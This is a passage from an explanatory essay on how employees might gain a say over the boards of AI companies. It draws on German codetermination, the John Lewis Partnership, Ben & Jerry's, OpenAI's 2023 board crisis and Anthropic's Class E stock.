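The method could still work against guardians who hold stock if someone else decides who qualifies as a guardian. OpenAI's Foundation is a self-appointing nonprofit, so that power seems to lie with its own directors. At Anthropic, it depends on the trust agreement. If stockholders can amend the agreement by a large enough majority, they might be able to impose term limits or a code of conduct on the trustees without changing the Trust's stock.

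OpenAI could also renegotiate its arrangement. Fried said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. Unlike the owner of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI would need permission from public officials to make that change.

### The mission without its old board

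Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. Its spokesperson told Food Processing in September 2026 that the company had recently taken positions on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights, and criticised the Trump administration over postal voting. This counts against Cohen's prediction that Magnum will destroy the brand, and suggests that an owner may keep a mission that helps sell the product. But the directors' main complaint was about statements the owner did not want made, especially on Gaza. Management approved these recent campaigns, so they don't show whether the company would still take a position its owner disliked.

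Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in October that Cohen and Greenfield were discussing a plan to make Ben & Jerry's a company independent of Magnum, with shares for its ordinary employees. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale. Cohen acknowledged that he could only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell.

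## Whether staff can be given a vote on directors

The plan Cohen and Greenfield are discussing would give shares to ordinary employees of Ben & Jerry's. Employee shareholders vote in proportion to their holdings, which at most companies are too small to decide who sits on the board. Another approach gives employees rights over directors because they work at the company. German law has required this of large companies for decades, and the British retailer John Lewis lets a staff council dismiss its chair. Anthropic created a special class of stock for employees when it listed its shares, but that stock seems to relate more to the Long-Term Benefit Trust than to electing directors.

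### Seats for employees in Germany

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints, oversees and dismisses the management board's members. Under a system called codetermination, employees elect part of the supervisory board, whether or not they own shares.

| Employees in Germany | Seats that staff elect |
|---|---|
| More than 500, up to 2,000 | One third |
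| More than 2,000, up to 10,000 | 6 of 12 |
| More than 10,000, up to 20,000 | 8 of 16 |
| More than 20,000 | 10 of 20 |

The Codetermination Act of 1976 sets the rules for companies with more than 2,000 employees, except coal and steel producers, which have their own rules. Trade unions nominate two or three of the staff's directors, and another must be a senior manager, who may see a dispute much as the management board does.

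Under section 23 of the Act, only the staff's side can remove these directors early without going to court, and doing so is difficult. For an ordinary employee's seat, three quarters of the employees entitled to vote must first ask for a removal vote. Removal then needs three quarters of the votes cast in a secret ballot. In larger companies, delegates elected by the staff usually vote instead. Only the union that nominated a union director can start that director's removal.

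Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who can vote. A petition to remove an ordinary employee's representative needs 2,250 signatures, which is harder to reach than the 1,500 votes needed in the ballot that follows if 2,000 people vote. If only half the workforce wanted the director removed, the petition would fail and the director would stay until the next election.

Shareholders have no vote on these seats, just as investors in Delaware have no vote on removing another class's director without cause. Shareholders can remove their own directors, by default with three quarters of the votes cast. A court can remove a director from either side for a serious reason, such as a grave breach of duty, if a majority of the supervisory board asks it to.

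Staff with half the seats still cannot outvote a united shareholder side. The supervisory board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority, which is eight votes on a board of twelve. If nobody gets that many, the shareholders' directors choose the chair and the staff's directors choose the deputy. If a vote is tied and a repeat vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote, so six shareholder directors can defeat six staff directors by seven votes to six.

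The same applies to hiring and dismissing members of the management board, although the process is slower. The first ballot requires a two-thirds majority of the supervisory board. If that vote fails, a committee with members from both sides tries to find a compromise, and the chair can use the extra vote only after another deadlock. The staff's directors can therefore delay the dismissal of a chief executive they support, but they cannot prevent it alone.

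Staff directors have more power when the shareholders' directors disagree. If one of the six shareholder directors joins the staff's side, it wins by seven votes to five and the chair's extra vote is not used. A shareholder director worried about a dangerous product would have six potential allies on such a board. On an ordinary board of twelve, that director would need the support of six other shareholder appointees.

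### What researchers found when the rule changed

Companies with staff directors tend to be larger and older than those without, so a simple comparison reveals little about the directors' effect. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, addresses this problem by using a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations generally had to give staff a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform then abolished the requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The paper compares companies incorporated shortly before the change with those incorporated shortly after it. As a check, it also examines limited liability companies founded around the same time, whose rules had not changed.

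Jäger and his colleagues found that companies with staff directors had more capital than similar companies, both in total and per worker. Critics of codetermination had predicted that owners would invest less, because staff directors could demand higher pay once the money had been spent on buildings and machines. The companies with staff directors did not pay higher wages, and they outsourced less of their work. The study found no clear effect on profits.

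Better evidence on staff turnover comes from Finland, which gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation in 1991. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer report in *Voice at Work* that the change had no effect on how many people chose to leave. Their interviews and surveys suggest that the representatives helped staff and managers share information but gave staff little extra power.

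That result is evidence against the hope that employees of AI companies would be less inclined to threaten to leave if they had a voice on the board. But few Finnish workers could have expected a rival to hire all their colleagues at once, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

Neither study measured whether staff directors made products safer or kept a company to its mission. The German companies compared were small, and the shareholders' directors could always outvote the staff directors, who held a third of the seats. The findings do weaken the argument that staff directors drive away investment. They don't show what employees would do if caution threatened the value of their shares, because the typical German worker has no large stake in the company.

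### A council that can dismiss the chair

The John Lewis Partnership, which owns the John Lewis department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets, goes further than German law by letting a council elected by staff dismiss the chair. A trust owns the business for the benefit of its staff, who elect a Partnership Council of about 60 people. The council elects some of the directors. Under the Partnership's constitution, it can also dismiss the chair by a two-thirds vote if it decides that the chair has failed in the job or is no longer suited to it.

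On a council of 60, that takes 40 votes, so 21 members can keep a chair in office. The council questions the chair regularly and can express a view without trying to dismiss anyone. It did so in May 2023, after the Partnership reported a £234 million loss and paid no bonus, and after reports that the chair, Sharon White, was considering bringing in outside investors. The council voted that it did not have confidence in her performance over the previous year, but in a second vote it supported her staying on as chair.

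Neither vote was a motion to dismiss White. In October 2023 she announced that she would not seek a second term, and a successor took over in September 2024. The votes may have influenced her decision, but the financial losses alone could have led her to it.

The two votes let the staff's representatives criticise her record without creating a vacancy. OpenAI's employees had no such option in 2023, when their main way of opposing the board was to threaten to leave.

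John Lewis is a favourable case for staff control because the staff's interests largely coincide with the company's purpose. Employees who resist outside investors are protecting both the Partnership's founding idea and their own claim on its profits. At an AI developer the two can conflict, because a delay for safety reasons may serve the mission but make the staff poorer.

### Anthropic's employee stock

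Before Anthropic's listing, employees as a group elected none of its directors. According to loops, holders of common stock elected two, holders of voting preferred stock elected one, and the Trust was entitled to elect four. The listing added Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock votes on "certain limited matters", but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) does not list them or give the majority they require.

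Class E stock does not appear to give staff a vote in ordinary elections of directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) divides the general vote entirely between the founders' share and Class A stock, so staff do not seem able to remove directors either.

Zinner also notes that one of the Trust's four seats needs some further approval. If that approval had to come from Class E holders, employees would have a veto over one director, but the cover of the registration statement doesn't link Class E to the approval. Staff have no part in choosing the trustees, who must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing a new trustee.

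Many employees also own Class A shares, but the founders' share outweighs all of those together, as Lichtenberg notes.

Class E may matter more for the Trust's own future, if thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that employees would get stock with "tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues". Popular AI describes the stock as voting on "specified protections". The two descriptions are compatible but could refer to quite different rights.

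Staff could be given a consent right, so that the founders would need employees' approval to weaken the Trust. Staff could then block a change but not start one, and even selfish employees could do no more harm than the founders could have done without them. Alternatively, Class E could be given the deciding vote when the Trust and the founders disagree. Employees could then take power away from the Trust over its objection, so the Trust would have to consider its popularity with the people whose work its directors oversee.

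thezvi says that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. A few early employees could therefore hold most of the votes, while a safety researcher hired last year would have very little say. If 100 early employees each pledged a million shares and 5,200 others each pledged 10,000, the early employees would have 100 million of the 152 million votes, or about 66 per cent, despite being less than 2 per cent of the staff.

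A good reason to count pledged shares is that employees who have promised to give shares away gain less personally from a higher share price, so they may be more willing to accept a costly delay. The pledge does not remove the conflict entirely, because a higher price also means more money for the charities they support, and they may have kept other shares. Early employees have probably had the most stock to pledge, and they are also likely to have the closest ties to the founders.

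Some people who discuss Anthropic's governance online have suggested giving large holders fewer votes per share, for instance by giving each holder votes equal to the square root of their shares. In the example, each early employee would then have 1,000 votes and each of the others 100, and the early group's share of the vote would fall from 66 per cent to about 16 per cent. Outside investors could get around this by splitting their shares among many accounts, but a company knows who its employees are and could limit each of them to one account.

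The cover says that Class E goes to employees, but not what happens to the stock when someone leaves. If former employees kept it, people who had joined a competitor might vote on Anthropic's future, but if they lost it, managers could change who votes by dismissing people. According to thezvi, the class expires when the founders' special share does, so employees would lose their votes just as public investors gained control of the three seats outside the Trust.

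### What staff know and what they have to lose

The best reason to give staff a formal right is that they often learn of a danger before the directors do. A director elected by OpenAI's staff might have heard about the suspicious activity that preceded the Hugging Face attack without waiting for managers to report it. But the employees who noticed it saw no need to stop the evaluation, so an earlier warning to the board might have changed nothing. People close to the work can also get used to its risks.

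Staff are also hard to replace, which already gives them power over a board. A vote would let them use some of that power without threatening to destroy the company. In 2023, some OpenAI employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return because they feared that everyone else would leave. In a secret ballot, they could have voted only on whether they had confidence in the directors, without having to guess how many colleagues were about to resign. The directors would also have learned more from the result, because they could not tell from a public letter which employees supported its demands and which were afraid to be the last to sign.

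Employees sometimes take a collective position on safety. The July 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* is evidence that more than a few employees were concerned about it. But no board had to act on the letter, and no director risked losing a seat by ignoring it. A letter also cannot show what a whole workforce thinks, because some people who agree are afraid to sign and those who disagree usually say nothing.

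On thezvi's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic's position that autumn was that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. Employees had no vote on this policy, whether they agreed with management or wanted the company to slow down alone, so we can't infer from the lack of a vote which side a ballot would have helped.

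The main argument against staff votes is that staff have a financial stake in the company. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes an offer that let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares back to the company, to a maximum of $2 million each. Anyone who reached the maximum must have held shares worth at least $10 million. The offer valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Business Standard, although existing holdings grew somewhat less than the valuation because the company had issued new shares.

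An employee with that much stock has a strong reason to vote against a director who delays a profitable model. The employee may also sincerely believe that the company is safer than its competitors and should stay ahead of them. A vote count would not show which motive led to each vote, and many employees probably have both.

Managers can also influence how staff vote. They decide who gets promoted, who works on the most interesting projects and often who hears about a problem. A chief executive can address the whole staff at any time, while outside directors may be strangers to most of them. If OpenAI's employees had had the power to remove directors in 2023, the roughly 91 per cent who threatened to leave could have passed even the German three-quarters test and lawfully removed the board, perhaps sooner than it was actually replaced.

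A single staff seat would have had a smaller effect. If OpenAI's board had included a seventh director elected by the staff, the four who voted to dismiss Altman would still have been a majority. That director might have warned the four how employees would react, but might also have warned Altman, so their plan would have been much harder to keep secret.

These objections are weaker if employees can only block changes to the mission or its guardians. Staff who vote selfishly could then keep a safeguard that is no longer useful, but they could not remove a cautious director. The objections are strongest against a right to remove the whole board, which would let a popular chief executive campaign against their own overseers.

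### Giving staff a seat in a Delaware company

A Delaware company's charter could create a class of stock for employees and let that class elect one director, though state law does not require companies to give employees board seats. If each of 800 employees held one such share, 401 of them could remove that director without cause. The charter could also have the company take back each share when its holder leaves.

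Where the seat comes from matters more than how staff fill it. If the trust in the seven-seat company gave up one of its four seats, it and the investors would have three directors each, and the staff director would decide any vote on which the two disagreed. If the investors gave up a seat, the trust would keep its majority, and the staff director would mainly provide information. Adding an eighth seat for staff would leave the trust with four of eight votes, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one on its own.

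Founders who want staff to advise the trust's directors without being able to overrule them would therefore either give staff one of the investors' seats or add two seats, one for staff and one for the trust. Investors would probably object to the first plan. The second would leave investors with three seats out of nine, a smaller share than before.

The staff's director would also need protection from managers. In Germany, employee directors who are required to work for the company lose their seats if they leave it, so the 1976 Act forbids the company to penalise employee directors for their work on the board. In much of the United States, an employer can dismiss most employees without giving a reason. If a charter required the staff's director to be a current employee, the chief executive could make that director ineligible by dismissing them. Magnum used new eligibility rules to similar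 effect at Ben & Jerry's. A safer charter would let a dismissed employee stay on the board until the staff had voted on a successor.
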